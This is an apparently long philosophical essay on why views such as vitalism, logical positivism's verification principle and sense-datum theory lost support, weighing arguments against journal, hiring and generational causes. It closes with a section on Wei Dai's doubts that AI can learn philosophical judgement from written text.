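It is hard to say how many people believed the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Sense-Data*, describes it as perhaps the orthodox view in the early twentieth century and reports that Moore called it "the accepted view". But Martin (2003) writes in *Sensible Appearances* that many philosophers discussed sense-data and few advocated them. He doesn't even count Ayer among the advocates, who had turned the theory into a proposal about language. Sense-datum theorists clearly set the terms of the debate, but like the positivists they may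 never have been a majority.

### The argument from illusion

The best-known argument for sense-data starts from cases in which things look different from how they are, as when strange lighting makes a white wall look yellow.

1. The wall looks yellow to you, but it is white.
2. If something looks yellow to you, you are directly aware of something that really is yellow.
3. So you are directly aware of something yellow, which can't be the wall.
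4. So you are not directly aware of the wall.
5. Seeing the wall in normal light is the same kind of experience, so you are not directly aware of the wall then either.
6. If you are not directly aware of physical objects even when they look exactly as they are, you never are.

It follows that we are never directly aware of physical objects. Sense-datum theorists then say that we are directly aware of sense-data instead.

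Price defended the fifth step by pointing out that illusions shade gradually into accurate perceptions. A distant ball looks like a flat disc, and as you walk towards it, it slowly begins to bulge. If you were aware of a sense-datum at the start, it would be odd to suddenly become aware of the ball's own surface on the way.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) explains, Craig French and Lee Walters argued in 2018 that you might be directly aware of the yellow thing and the wall together. To close the gap, a defender would have to add that being aware of one rules out being aware of the other. But French and Walters published their paper decades after most philosophers had stopped believing the conclusion.

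Most of the dispute has been about the second step, which Howard Robinson, a recent defender of sense-data, calls the Phenomenal Principle. It says that whenever something appears to someone to have a sensible quality, such as a colour or a shape, that person is aware of something that really has it. We don't reason like this about other states of mind. A child can want Santa Claus to visit even though Santa Claus doesn't exist. Price found the principle obvious for perception.

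C. D. Broad, another Cambridge philosopher, gave a reason for accepting the sense-datum theory. A tilted penny looks elliptical, and he asked why it should look elliptical rather than some other shape if nothing elliptical is before the mind. Just saying that things can look different from how they are doesn't answer his question.

In a hallucination there may be no wall, so we don't need the Phenomenal Principle to conclude that you are not aware of one. If hallucinating a wall and seeing one are fundamentally the same kind of experience, then seeing a wall can't consist in being directly aware of it. This argument is harder to resist than the one from illusion. But it shows only what we are not aware of. To conclude that we are aware of a yellow sense-datum instead, we still need something like Broad's reasoning.

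### How many speckles?

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, put a puzzle to Ayer about a speckled hen. Suppose you glance at a hen with 47 speckles on the side facing you. You see that it has a lot of speckles but couldn't say how many. How many speckles does your sense-datum have?

Ayer answered that the sense-datum has no definite number of speckles. But nothing can have many speckles without having some particular number of them, so this answer seems to make the sense-datum an impossible object.

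The other option is to say that the sense-datum has 47 speckles and you didn't have time to count them. This is more believable, but it undermines the claim that we know our sense-data with certainty. Roderick Chisholm, who published a paper on the puzzle in 1942, thought this was the more serious difficulty. Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) quotes his remark that we are "unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice".

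A sense-datum theorist could accept this and keep the rest of the theory. The Phenomenal Principle requires a sense-datum to have every quality that appears to you, but it allows the sense-datum to have other qualities that don't appear. So the hen is a serious problem for anyone who wants sense-data to be certain foundations for knowledge, but less of one for someone who only wants to explain how things look.

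The waterfall illusion is more damaging to the principle itself. After you stare at a waterfall, nearby rocks seem to move and also to stay where they are. If some object had every quality that appeared, it would have to move without changing its position. The theorist could say that some apparent qualities don't belong to any object, but would then have to explain why apparent colours and shapes always do.

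### Austin on illusions

J. L. Austin lectured against sense-data at Oxford from 1947, and the lectures came out as *Sense and Sensibilia* in 1962, after his death. He thought Ayer and Price had relied on a few badly understood words and a narrow choice of examples. If someone disguised a church as a barn, he said, we would see a church that looks like a barn, and nobody would suppose that we were seeing an immaterial barn.

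He also complained that a tilted penny is not an illusion in any ordinary sense, and that pennies, unlike cats, are untypical because they have fixed, sharp outlines. Rainbows and shadows don't fit well into a division between material things and sense-data. Even if we did need a special object to explain one strange case, he saw no reason to assume one in every case that looks similar.

Some of Austin's criticisms were unfair. Russell, Moore and Broad had argued from the fact that a round penny looks elliptical, without calling it an illusion. Austin also said little about Price's reasons for distinguishing several senses of words like "see". A sense-datum theorist can agree that we see the church, and add that we see it by being aware of barn-like shapes and colours. Austin showed that ordinary speakers don't accept the Phenomenal Principle, but Broad had offered it as an explanation, not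 as a report of how people talk.

Ayer replied in 1967 that illusions at least show we can go wrong when we take appearances at face value. He concluded that all our beliefs about physical objects go beyond what we are given and so rest on inference. This seems to assume that any belief that doesn't rest on inference must be infallible, and he didn't defend that assumption.

Gestalt psychologists, who studied how we perceive whole scenes, had raised a different doubt about the penny. They found that a circle at a moderate slant usually looks like a slanted circle, and that people see an ellipse only under special conditions or after training, such as learning to draw. Price could accept much of this, because he had noticed that the effect weakens beyond a few feet. The argument from illusion also needs only some cases where things look different from how they are, and no experiment has ruled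 those out.

### Sellars on the "given"

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher whom Price had taught at Oxford, attacked the idea that sense-data give us knowledge before we have learned anything. In 1956 he attributed to sense-datum theorists three claims that can't all be true:

- If you sense a red sense-datum, you thereby know, without inferring it, that it is red.
- You don't have to learn how to sense sense-data.
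- You do have to learn how to know facts such as that something is red.

The first two imply that a newborn baby could know that something is red, which contradicts the third. Sellars rejected the first because he thought that noticing that something is red requires the concept of red, which people acquire along with a network of other concepts when they learn a language.

But Russell had rejected the first claim too. He distinguished being acquainted with a red patch from knowing that it is red, which also takes a judgement. The problem also arises without sense-data, since someone who thinks that we are directly aware of tomatoes still has to explain how this awareness supports the belief that they are red. One reply to Sellars is that we can be aware of an exact shade without having a concept of it.

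A philosopher could therefore accept everything Sellars said about learning and still believe in sense-data. But Sellars weakened one of the main reasons for believing in them, because if we need a whole language to know anything about sense-data, knowledge can't start with them.

### Where would a sense-datum be?

If your sense-datum of a table has a shape, it presumably takes up space, and philosophers have had trouble saying where. It can't easily be in your brain, because the brain state involved in seeing a table is not table-shaped. It might be where the table is, but when you hallucinate a table, there is no table. If it is where it seems to be, the sense-data in a vivid dream about an imaginary city are in a place that doesn't exist. Broad and Price suggested that sense-data have a space of their own, but then it is unclear how events in physical space could affect them.

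This difficulty mattered more as physicalism became popular after 1950. Both the older encyclopedia entry and Martin connect the spread of physicalism with the decline of the sense-datum theory. Some defenders of the theory reject physicalism, so the objection is only as strong as the case for physicalism.

Physicalism can't be the whole explanation for the theory's low support today. Among respondents from the comparable departments in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 26% rejected physicalism and only 2% favoured sense-data. Even if every supporter of sense-data rejected physicalism, more than nine in ten of those who rejected physicalism did not favour sense-data.

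### Explaining illusions without extra objects

C. J. Ducasse in 1942 and Chisholm in 1957 answered Broad without positing an elliptical or yellow object. When someone smiles a broad smile, there is no smile apart from the smiling, and "broad" describes how the person smiles. According to their adverbial theory, "yellow" likewise describes how you experience the wall, so you are sensing "yellowly".

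In 1975 Frank Jackson pointed out a difficulty for the adverbial theory. If you see a brown square and a green triangle, then on this theory you are sensing brownly, squarely, greenly and triangularly. But that description also fits someone who sees a green square and a brown triangle. Matching colours to shapes is easy if there are two objects, but much harder if there are only ways of sensing. Adverbialists have proposed solutions, but the problem made their theory less attractive.

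Representational theorists compare an experience to a report. A newspaper can report a flood that never happened, and an experience can represent a white wall as yellow without anything yellow being there. The penny looks elliptical because the experience represents an ellipse. The comparison also makes the speckled hen much less puzzling, because a report can mention many speckles without giving a number. A report can also contradict itself, as the experience of the waterfall illusion seems to, whereas an object can't have contradictory properties.

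Elizabeth Anscombe helped start this approach in 1965, and David Armstrong soon argued that perceiving is just acquiring beliefs. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a problem for Armstrong's version because the two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal and so doesn't believe they are unequal. Most later representational theorists therefore treat experience as a kind of representation separate from belief. They still have to explain why seeing red feels like something when merely believing that a tomato is red may not. Some say this is a basic fact about perception, and others add felt qualities, or qualia, that don't represent anything.

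Disjunctivists stay closest to common sense. They think that when you see a wall, the wall itself is part of your experience, and that a hallucination is a different kind of event even if you can't tell the two apart. For an illusion, they can follow Austin and say that you are aware of a white wall that looks yellow. Their main difficulty is that a scientist might make someone hallucinate a pineapple by putting their brain into exactly the same state as the brain of someone looking at a real one. If that brain state is enough to produce one kind of experience in the person hallucinating, it is hard to see why it wouldn't produce the same kind in the person looking at the pineapple.

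Adverbialists and representational theorists avoid this difficulty because they agree with sense-datum theorists that hallucinating and seeing are the same kind of experience. So they accept that the experience of seeing a wall doesn't literally include the wall. They kept much of the old reasoning and rejected only the sense-data.

### Refuted or replaced?

The central objection, that objects can appear other than they are, was made long before the theory declined. Hume argued in 1748 that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, that the real table doesn't shrink, and that we must therefore be seeing only an image. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 that a table can appear to change without changing. The critical realists, a group of British and American philosophers, made the same objection in the 1910s. Broad knew their view well and rejected it because he thought it explained too little.

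If that objection had been enough, the theory should have failed before it became popular. By the 1960s, its critics had several developed theories that answered Broad's question, which Reid did not have. Replacement by these theories is therefore the better explanation for why so few philosophers have gone back to sense-data. The hen and the waterfall helped because representational theorists could handle them more easily.

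Replacement by a rival theory explains the start of the decline less well, because the sense-datum theory was already losing support in the 1950s and the representational theory became popular only later. *The Theory of Sense-Data in Twentieth-Century British Philosophy* (List, 1969) names Wittgenstein, Ryle and Austin as major critics, and none of them is known for a rival theory of this kind. The adverbial theory already existed by then, but philosophers did not return to sense-data in large numbers after Jackson objected to the adverbial theory in 1975.

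Some of the theory's early loss of support may have had little to do with anyone's arguments. Martin points out that Moore and Russell wanted sense-data to be independent of the mind because they were arguing against idealism, and they thought sensing was a clear case of knowing something that doesn't depend on us. Later philosophers didn't share this preoccupation. Martin also describes Austin's attacks as the high point of interest in perception among English-speaking philosophers. When the subject became popular again, philosophers had different concerns, and an alternative theory was already available.

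### Is the question closed?

The PhilPapers Surveys asked which theory of perceptual experience people favoured. These are the figures for comparable departments.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| Qualia theory (experiences have felt qualities of their own) | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| Disjunctivism | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Sense-datum theory | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 42.2% | 47.0% |

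No theory has replaced the sense-datum theory the way biochemistry replaced the vital force. Representationalism is the most popular theory on the list, but fewer than a third of respondents chose it, and its share didn't grow between the surveys. The large "other" group includes people who skipped the question or didn't know enough to answer, so it doesn't show that a popular theory is missing from the list.

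PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives a higher figure of 5% for sense-data among all respondents in 2020. That figure leaves out the 462 of 1,785 people who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it, and includes people who chose more than one theory. By the table's method of counting, the figure is about 3%, so the 5% isn't a sign of a revival.

Jackson's career is useful evidence because he defended sense-data at length and then stopped believing in them. *Perception* (1977) rejects the argument from illusion and argues instead that we see a table by seeing the surface that faces us, and see that surface by seeing a coloured patch. Physicists don't need colours to explain how objects affect our eyes, so Jackson concluded that colours are not in the physical world and that the patch must be mental. A representational theorist can reply that the experience might represent the colour without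 there being a coloured patch anywhere.

Jackson eventually agreed. By the early 2000s he had accepted both physicalism and a representational theory. One reason was that if non-physical qualities have no effect on the brain, they can't be what makes us remember or talk about them. He then needed to explain why experience seems to involve such qualities, and the representational theory let him say that redness is a property that experience represents things as having. His change of mind fits the replacement account well, since he gave up sense-data when he had a general reason to doubt them and another way to explain what they had been used to explain.

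Other philosophers still defend sense-data. Robinson did so in 1994 and again in 2022, and thinks that they lead to idealism, the view Moore and Russell had hoped to escape. *A Theory of Sense-Data* (Lee 2024), which won the Marc Sanders Prize in Philosophy of Mind, describes sense-data as private and rather like pictures in the head. Lee tries to fit them into the physical world by treating them as neural states as they appear from the first-person point of view. That would give them a location, but Lee still has to explain how a neural state can have the qualities that appear to us, even though a surgeon looking at it would see nothing red or round.

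## What did the correcting in these cases?

People seem to have given up all three views for good reasons. Experimenters explained processes that vitalists had thought no one could explain, logicians and the positivists themselves found faults in the verification principle, and philosophers of perception developed other accounts of how things look. But a view can also disappear, whether it is true or false, because scholars retire, lose interest in old questions or hire people who think as they do.

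### Seven possible causes

An event can explain a view's decline only if it came at the right time. To tell whether the event was needed, we also have to ask whether the view would have declined without it. We apply both checks in the table.

| Possible cause | Vitalism | Verification principle | Sense-datum theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiments | Right time; vitalism would probably have survived without them | None | Early enough, but they affected only some of the examples |
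| Formal refutation | None | Right time; other objections would probably have been enough | None, though the speckled hen and the waterfall came close |
| Applying the view to itself | None | Too early to explain the end, and Carnap had a reply | None |
| Criticism by its own supporters | Little | Right time; outsiders would probably have found the same faults | Jackson changed his mind decades after the decline |
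| A rival that explains the same facts at less cost | Right time; probably needed to stop a revival | Right time, if we count Hempel's comparison of whole theories | Mostly too late for the start; probably needed to stop a revival |
| Loss of the original motive | Gradual, and mostly a result of the experiments | Later than the main objections | Right time; effect unknown |
| Replacement of people | Right time; effect unknown | Right time, but leading members had already changed their minds | Right time; effect unknown |

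We can only guess what would have happened otherwise, but some guesses are better than others. If Buchner's yeast juice had not fermented sugar, vitalists would have had no reason to stop saying that fermentation needs living cells. Church's proof probably mattered less. Carnap had already abandoned the strict version of the verification principle, Berlin had shown that Ayer's first definition failed, and Hempel listed many other failures in 1950. Without Church's proof, Ayer's second definition might have lasted a few more years.

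Critics were already saying in the 1930s that the principle failed its own test, yet the positivists stayed influential for another twenty years.

Criticism by a view's own supporters, such as Hempel's, seems especially trustworthy because they would rather not find the fault. Driesch, like Hempel, changed his mind against his own expectations, but he moved from a roughly correct view to a false one. He expected to confirm Roux's mechanistic result, accepted the contrary result from his sea urchins, and ended up a vitalist. Such a change of mind is a good sign that someone was willing to follow the evidence, but they may still have misread it.

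Rival theories seem to matter most for keeping a rejected view from coming back. Later explanations of development and perception have probably done this for entelechy and sense-data. The positivists' case fits this pattern less well, since nobody found a better test of meaning. But Hempel's advice to compare whole theories let people go on criticising empty explanations without such a test.

One original motive for believing in sense-data, Moore and Russell's campaign against idealism, also weakened. But many of their successors still wanted foundations for knowledge that were beyond doubt, and sense-data seemed to supply them. So the weakening of the first motive was probably not enough to make philosophers abandon the theory.

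### Politics, journals and jobs

Some historians think that philosophers give arguments too much credit for these changes. Reisch (2005), in *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science*, makes this case about logical empiricism, the usual name for the later form of positivism. Through the Unity of Science movement, Neurath and several of his allies hoped to coordinate the sciences so that people could use them to plan modern life, and to teach ordinary citizens enough about science to see through reactionary rhetoric. They brought this programme to the United States in the 1930s. By the 1970s, philosophers remembered logical empiricism as a set of doctrines about observation and scientific method, with no social aims.

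Reisch argues that political pressure during the Cold War transformed the movement "at least partly, if not mainly", though he doesn't deny that Quine and other critics had a point. He expects some philosophers to object that politics could only have delayed the study of truth and meaning, because it can't affect truth and meaning themselves. He replies that philosophy of science is something people do, with goals and methods that they choose and teach. Political pressure can affect those choices, just as McCarthyism affected what Hollywood studios produced.

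The Vienna Circle predicted in its 1929 manifesto that a few members would prefer to live withdrawn "on the icy slopes of logic". *Values, Axioms, and the Icy Slopes of Logic*, a later chapter of Reisch's book, describes whole communities of intellectuals withdrawing in the same way after the war, as specialised and nonpartisan work became the norm.

The timing fits the loss of the social programme much better than it fits the failure of the verification principle. Carnap was already weakening the principle in the 1930s, Ayer admitted Berlin's objection in 1946, and the validity of Church's proof doesn't depend on politics. Universities had not shut the movement out, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism*, it had representatives at most major American universities and plenty of journals to publish in.

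Reisch does explain why most philosophers of science stopped working on the idea that philosophers should help coordinate the sciences for public purposes. The technical history can't explain this, because nobody refuted the idea. Neurath's death in 1945 probably contributed too.

Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, study the effect of a small number of editors. They divide the philosophy of the time into speculative work, which makes broad claims about the universe and human nature, and critical work, which avoids such claims and analyses language, science or common sense. They classify roughly 50% of the articles published in 1944–7 in *The Philosophical Review*, one of the three most influential journals in English, as speculative, 30% as critical and 20% as historical. In 1950–5, only about 10% (nine papers) were speculative, while 65% were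 analytic and 25% historical.

The change began in 1948, and Katzav and Vaesen trace it to Cornell University, whose philosophers edited the journal. Arthur Murphy became head of the department in 1946, and within about a year it hired two prominent analytic philosophers, Max Black and Norman Malcolm. Two long-serving speculative editors retired in 1948 and 1949. Murphy himself, however, was not an analytic philosopher and wanted to combine the two approaches. Katzav and Vaesen suspect that the older editors' tolerance made it easier for less tolerant people to take over.

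Katzav and Vaesen consider other explanations. McCarthyism began to affect universities in about 1949, a year too late to be the cause. The American Philosophical Association's presidential addresses remained as varied as before, so speculative philosophers had not run out of things to write. Most of the analytic contributors were already established, so they were not young philosophers who had been waiting for space. But Katzav and Vaesen don't claim that arguments had no influence on the wider rise of analytic philosophy, and they take no position on whether the excluded work deserved to continue.

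Their evidence is strong for one journal. It does not explain the fall of positivism, because positivists and their critics both counted as critical philosophers, and the new editors favoured that whole group. In 1951 they printed *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* as their survey article on critical philosophy. The people who lost space had never accepted the ban on metaphysics.

In *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy*, Verhaegh (2025) looks at hiring instead, using records from Princeton, Yale and Columbia. Until the early 1950s, senior philosophers at all three worked against the scientific philosophy that many of their students liked. When those professors retired, their successors at Princeton and Yale tried to balance scientific and "humanistic" philosophy. In 1955, for example, Princeton hired Hempel to represent the scientific side and Gregory Vlastos, a specialist in ancient philosophy,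 to represent the humanistic side.

The balance didn't last. Student numbers were growing fast and few graduates had training in modern logic, so analytic philosophers could negotiate high salaries and light teaching loads. University administrators treated the salaries as a sign of quality, so other universities wanted analytic philosophers too. Yale resisted and lost four philosophers to Pittsburgh in two years. Between 1957 and 1982, Yale fell from second to thirteenth place in national rankings, while Princeton rose from sixth to a tie for first.

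A shortage of logicians can raise their salaries whether or not their philosophical views are true. But the job market doesn't explain why students liked scientific philosophy before it paid well. Verhaegh's records don't show whether those students found the arguments better or just preferred the style.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a related idea in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, it identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

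To estimate what would have happened if these scientists had lived, the authors took the papers that each had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They built a small subfield around each paper, using an algorithm that finds related articles by their wording and subject keywords and ignores who cites or works with whom. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by prominent scientists who had not died, matching for journal, year, number of authors, citations and the scientist's age. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the affected subfields minus the change in the matched ones.

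After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Within five years the gain had fully offset the loss. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield and had not been rivals within it. They wrote on its central questions, using more recent ideas from elsewhere. The estimated rise in their papers was about 38% among the top 1% by citations, with no clear rise among the least cited half.

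Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep others out of the field. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award government grants, and three edited journals. The rise was larger where the scientist had been especially eminent, so the paper suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure.

This is good evidence that one person can affect what a field works on, but much weaker evidence about how fields correct mistakes. The newcomers' papers did not necessarily contradict earlier findings, and the newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they were giving up work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. Most philosophers work alone or in very small groups, and Azoulay and colleagues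 suggest that fields where people work this way may change more easily, though they warn against applying their results to other subjects.

Deaths don't explain the decline of the sense-data theory. Russell, Broad and Price were all alive in the late 1960s, by which time the theory had lost most of its support. Changes of job fit the dates better. Moore's Cambridge professorship went to Wittgenstein in 1939, and his editorship of *Mind*, Britain's leading philosophy journal, went to Ryle in 1947. Both successors were major critics of sense-data. Katzav and Vaesen report that Moore and Ryle each narrowed what *Mind* published, but they measured approaches to philosophy, not theories of perception. But when Price retired from his Oxford chair in 1959, it went to Ayer, who still defended talk of sense-data.

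### The selection problem

Vitalism, logical positivism and the sense-datum theory are famous as mistakes. If we choose cases for that reason, we will naturally find that the views people abandoned were mistaken.

Suppose there are 100 false theories and 100 true ones, and that fashion removes 20 of each. A historian who studied only the false theories that had disappeared would find 20 corrected errors and might give fashion the credit. To learn whether a cause tracks the truth, we also need to know how often it removes true theories. We can write this as a rule for updating the odds:

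odds that a view is false after people drop it = odds beforehand × (chance of dropping it if false ÷ chance of dropping it if true).

In the example, both chances are 20%, so the ratio is 1 and the theory's disappearance is no evidence of whether it was true or false. If a test removed 80% of false theories and only 5% of true ones, the ratio would be 16, and even odds that a theory was false would become 16 to 1 once the test removed it. These figures are invented. Nobody has the real ones, because nobody has a list of true philosophical theories.

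Another difficulty is that whatever led people to abandon a view may also have shaped our opinion of it. This isn't a serious worry for vitalism, since biologists can show how yeast ferments sugar without relying on philosophers' opinions. Nor is it one for Ayer's second definition, because anyone can check Church's proof. But the case against sense-data depends much more on the judgement of present-day philosophers, who learned the subject after the theory had gone out of favour. If Robinson is right to defend sense-data, philosophers dropped a true theory.

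The sample also leaves out every mistake that nobody has noticed. Three successful corrections are compatible with a very low rate of success.

### Views that came back

One partial remedy is to look at views that philosophers dismissed and later took seriously again. If a cause helped to remove those views too, its role in removing a view is weaker evidence that the view was wrong.

The positivists' argument against metaphysics lost its force when nobody could make the verification principle work, and metaphysics recovered. So an argument can look precise and persuade very able people, yet lead them to abandon a subject for a bad reason. Not all of the speculative work that *The Philosophical Review* stopped printing came back. Alfred North Whitehead, who described reality as made of events rather than lasting things, was central to the journal before 1949 and has never regained that position.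 Perhaps he didn't deserve to, but the change of editors didn't show that his views were wrong.

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness, or something like it, is present in the basic parts of matter. Several well-known philosophers defended it around 1900, few did in the middle of the century, and it became a serious option again from the 1990s. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 8% of those who answered a question on theories of consciousness favoured it. (Some of them may not have meant it very literally, since far fewer said that particles are conscious.)

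The main objection to panpsychism barely changed in that time. William James asked in 1890 how many tiny experiences could combine into one large one, and panpsychists still have no agreed answer. But opinions of the rival theories did change. In the 1950s and 1960s, many philosophers expected to explain the mind in physical terms without supposing that matter is conscious. Some later decided that these explanations, though they assumed less, left out experience itself, and so panpsychism looked less extravagant.

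Virtue ethicists start from what a good person is like, whereas most other moral theorists start from rules or results. Aristotle is their usual model. By the early twentieth century, most English-speaking moral philosophers had lost interest in this approach, although nobody had refuted it. They were asking instead which acts are right and what moral words mean. In 1958 Anscombe argued that talk of moral obligation made little sense without a divine lawgiver and that philosophers should go back to studying virtues and the psychology behind them. By 2009, 18% of respondents to the PhilPapers Survey favoured virtue ethics.

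No experiment like Buchner's or proof like Church's counted against any of these three views. They lost support because of an argument with a faulty premise, a rival that seemed to need fewer assumptions, a change of interests and, at one journal at least, a change of editors. All of these except the faulty premise are also among the possible causes of the decline of sense-data.

Three famous revivals are a small sample, and the revivals themselves could have been the mistakes. Either way, philosophers were wrong at least once about whether these views deserved attention, unless their evidence changed in between. Their evidence about metaphysics did change, because they learned that the verification principle didn't work. It is hard to name a comparable discovery for virtue ethics.

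The revivals also suggest how long a rejected view might take to return. Panpsychism was out of favour for roughly half a century before it returned. Sense-data have been out of favour for only slightly longer, so their continued unpopularity is not yet much of an argument against them.

### Which causes track the truth?

We can't measure how often each cause removes true theories, but sometimes we can see why it would rarely do so. If fermentation had needed living cells, Buchner's juice would almost certainly not have caused any. If Ayer's second definition had kept out nonsense, Church could not have found a valid proof that it lets almost anything in. The clearest reason to say that the experiment and the proof tracked the truth is that their results would have been very unlikely if the views they tested had been true.

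Buchner's experiment and Church's proof corrected only specific claims. Buchner didn't show that embryos lack an entelechy, and Church didn't show that every possible test of meaning fails. Driesch's experiments were also sound, but he drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Applying a view to itself works in much the same way when it exposes a real contradiction, since a contradictory claim can't be true. But it rules out only the claim as stated, so once Carnap had turned the principle into a proposal, his critics needed a different argument.

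Criticism by supporters is useful for a different reason. Hempel's doubts are more credible than an opponent's because we can rule out hostility to the view as their source. We still have to check the objection itself, as Driesch's conversion shows.

A theory's simplicity counts in its favor only if it explains the same facts as its rival. Biochemists could test whether their theories did, because those theories predicted what would happen when they removed an enzyme or changed a gene. Vitalists had no comparable predictions. Philosophers of perception have no such test. Critics of the representational theory say that it leaves out what seeing red is like, and there is no agreed method for settling whether they are right.

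Philosophical opinion can change because philosophers lose their motive for holding a view or because new people replace them, but neither is a reliable sign that the old view was wrong. Both can still help a good objection gain acceptance. A newcomer with no reputation to protect may take the objection seriously when an established professor won't, and someone who no longer cares about refuting idealism may judge sense-data more fairly. But a new generation can ignore a good theory just as easily, and the history of virtue ethics suggests it sometimes does.

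We have strong reasons to think that experiments corrected a mistake about life and that logic corrected one about Ayer's definition. Philosophers dropped the sense-datum theory with less help from experiments or proofs, and it is harder to show that they were right to drop it.

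## Can philosophical judgement be learned from the written record?

A language model can learn Church's proof and Buchner's experiment from text, because both men published their work. It may be harder to learn how Hempel judged, after some twenty years of failed attempts to find a test of meaning, that it was useless to look for another. Wei Dai has argued since 2019 that machines may not acquire this kind of judgement by imitating philosophers' writing. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

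### A slow method for questions that have no other

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Philosophy may work on any subject, but it is slow, and someone can spend a lifetime on one problem without gaining much confidence in an answer. So people have often used it to look for faster methods. For example, they worked out how to do science instead of answering each question about nature by argument. Dai hopes that metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tackle its problems, could lead to faster methods for philosophy itself.

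Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of argument would end every philosophical dispute, because someone may always find another counterargument.

Dai compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idealised computer that Schmidhuber defined in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, this machine may run for ever and revise what it has written. It solves a problem if its output settles on the right answer after finitely many changes.

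Suppose we want to know whether a program will ever stop. No ordinary program can answer this correctly in every case, but a General Turing Machine can. It writes "no", runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its answer is wrong for at most a finite time. But if you check after a thousand years and see "no", you can't tell whether that answer is final.

Dai thinks we are in the same position with philosophy. Panpsychism fits the comparison well, since it was out of favour for about half a century before it came back, and nobody knows where opinion will settle. Ayer's second definition fits badly, because the case against it was complete as soon as Church published his proof. The comparison is also optimistic, because a General Turing Machine that solves a problem settles on the right answer by definition, while philosophers might keep changing their minds forever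 or settle on a mistake.

### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's standards

If we had a machine like this and couldn't take it apart, we might train a model to imitate its output. Dai sees two problems with this. The machine may have hidden internal states that affect its later output. And unless we understand how the machine works, we can't tell whether our copy will settle on the same answers or has only matched its output so far.

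To apply this to philosophers, Dai divides their reasoning into three activities:

- They propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- They evaluate the ones they already have.
- In response to past arguments, they update a hidden state that changes how they propose and evaluate.

For example, a philosopher who studies Church's proof might become quicker to suspect any definition that lets its user add premises and lose interest in repairing such definitions, and these changes might never appear in print.

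Evaluation looks like the easiest of these to learn. A developer could train a model on people's judgements of arguments, generate a huge number of new arguments, and keep the ones the model rates highest. Dai thinks this might work but sees no good reason to be confident that it would. One danger is that the model's standards would stay fixed. A model trained on the Vienna Circle's judgements in 1930, for example, might have kept finding better and better arguments that metaphysics is nonsense.

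Dai worries that there is too little material from which AI could learn to propose arguments. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, which Dai wrote in 2024, compares the problem to that of image generators at the time, which drew beautiful landscapes but gave people four or six fingers, partly because hands take up little of most photographs. Dai says that good philosophy is likewise a small part of the training text, and that much of what people label "philosophy" is no help. But a developer can photograph more hands, and anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, whereas nobody has a quick way to produce more good philosophy or an easy way to tell whether a model's philosophy is getting better. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai later noted and as we would expect when feedback is that easy.

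A commenter asked why models wouldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature and human ratings. The commenter granted that raters might reward philosophy that only looks good, but said they might do the same with economic policy. Dai replied that we can probably recover from bad economic policies, and uncertainty about the other questions leaves a lot of room for risk. This is a reason to care more about mistakes in philosophy, but it doesn't show that philosophy is harder to learn.

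Dai says the hidden state is hard or impossible to learn because nobody can observe it, but that seems too strong. A language model can't observe an author's mood either, but it can often infer the mood from one paragraph and use it to predict the next. If a change in a philosopher's standards affects what they write later, their later writing is evidence of the change. The difficulty may again be a shortage of data. Philosophers rarely change their standards, and when they do, they may leave only a few pages of evidence of what happened.

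Another commenter suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning not used to train them. The commenter thought we could start to trust the models if they kept agreeing as they improved. Dai answered that they might all fail on a class of problems that nobody has thought of yet, and so nobody would test.

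### What Hempel and Carnap left on paper

Hempel is a good case for this model because he published his changes of mind over several decades. By 1965, fifteen years after his survey of the failed tests of meaning, he was treating meaningfulness as a matter of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. Systems whose non-logical terms all refer to something observable were at one end, and systems with hardly any bearing on what we might observe were at the other.

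A reader can follow these steps and check the counterexamples, so we have a good record of what Hempel and others proposed and how they evaluated it. We know much less about why Hempel gave up the search, when Ayer had answered Berlin's objection with a new definition. Hempel was writing after Church's proof, which explains part of the difference, but one more counterexample isn't enough to show when to give up. That decision depended on his sense of which projects were still promising, which is the kind of thing Dai's hidden state includes.

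Hempel's other major change of mind is more troubling, because the reasons he published may not be the ones that persuaded him. In the 1960s he gave up the Received View of scientific theories. On this view, a theory consists of abstract formulas and correspondence rules, which connect the terms in the formulas to things we can observe, as when a rule connects temperature to thermometer readings. The philosopher Frederick Suppe later recalled that the view "died" one night in 1969, when Hempel told an audience of 1,200 why he was abandoning it.

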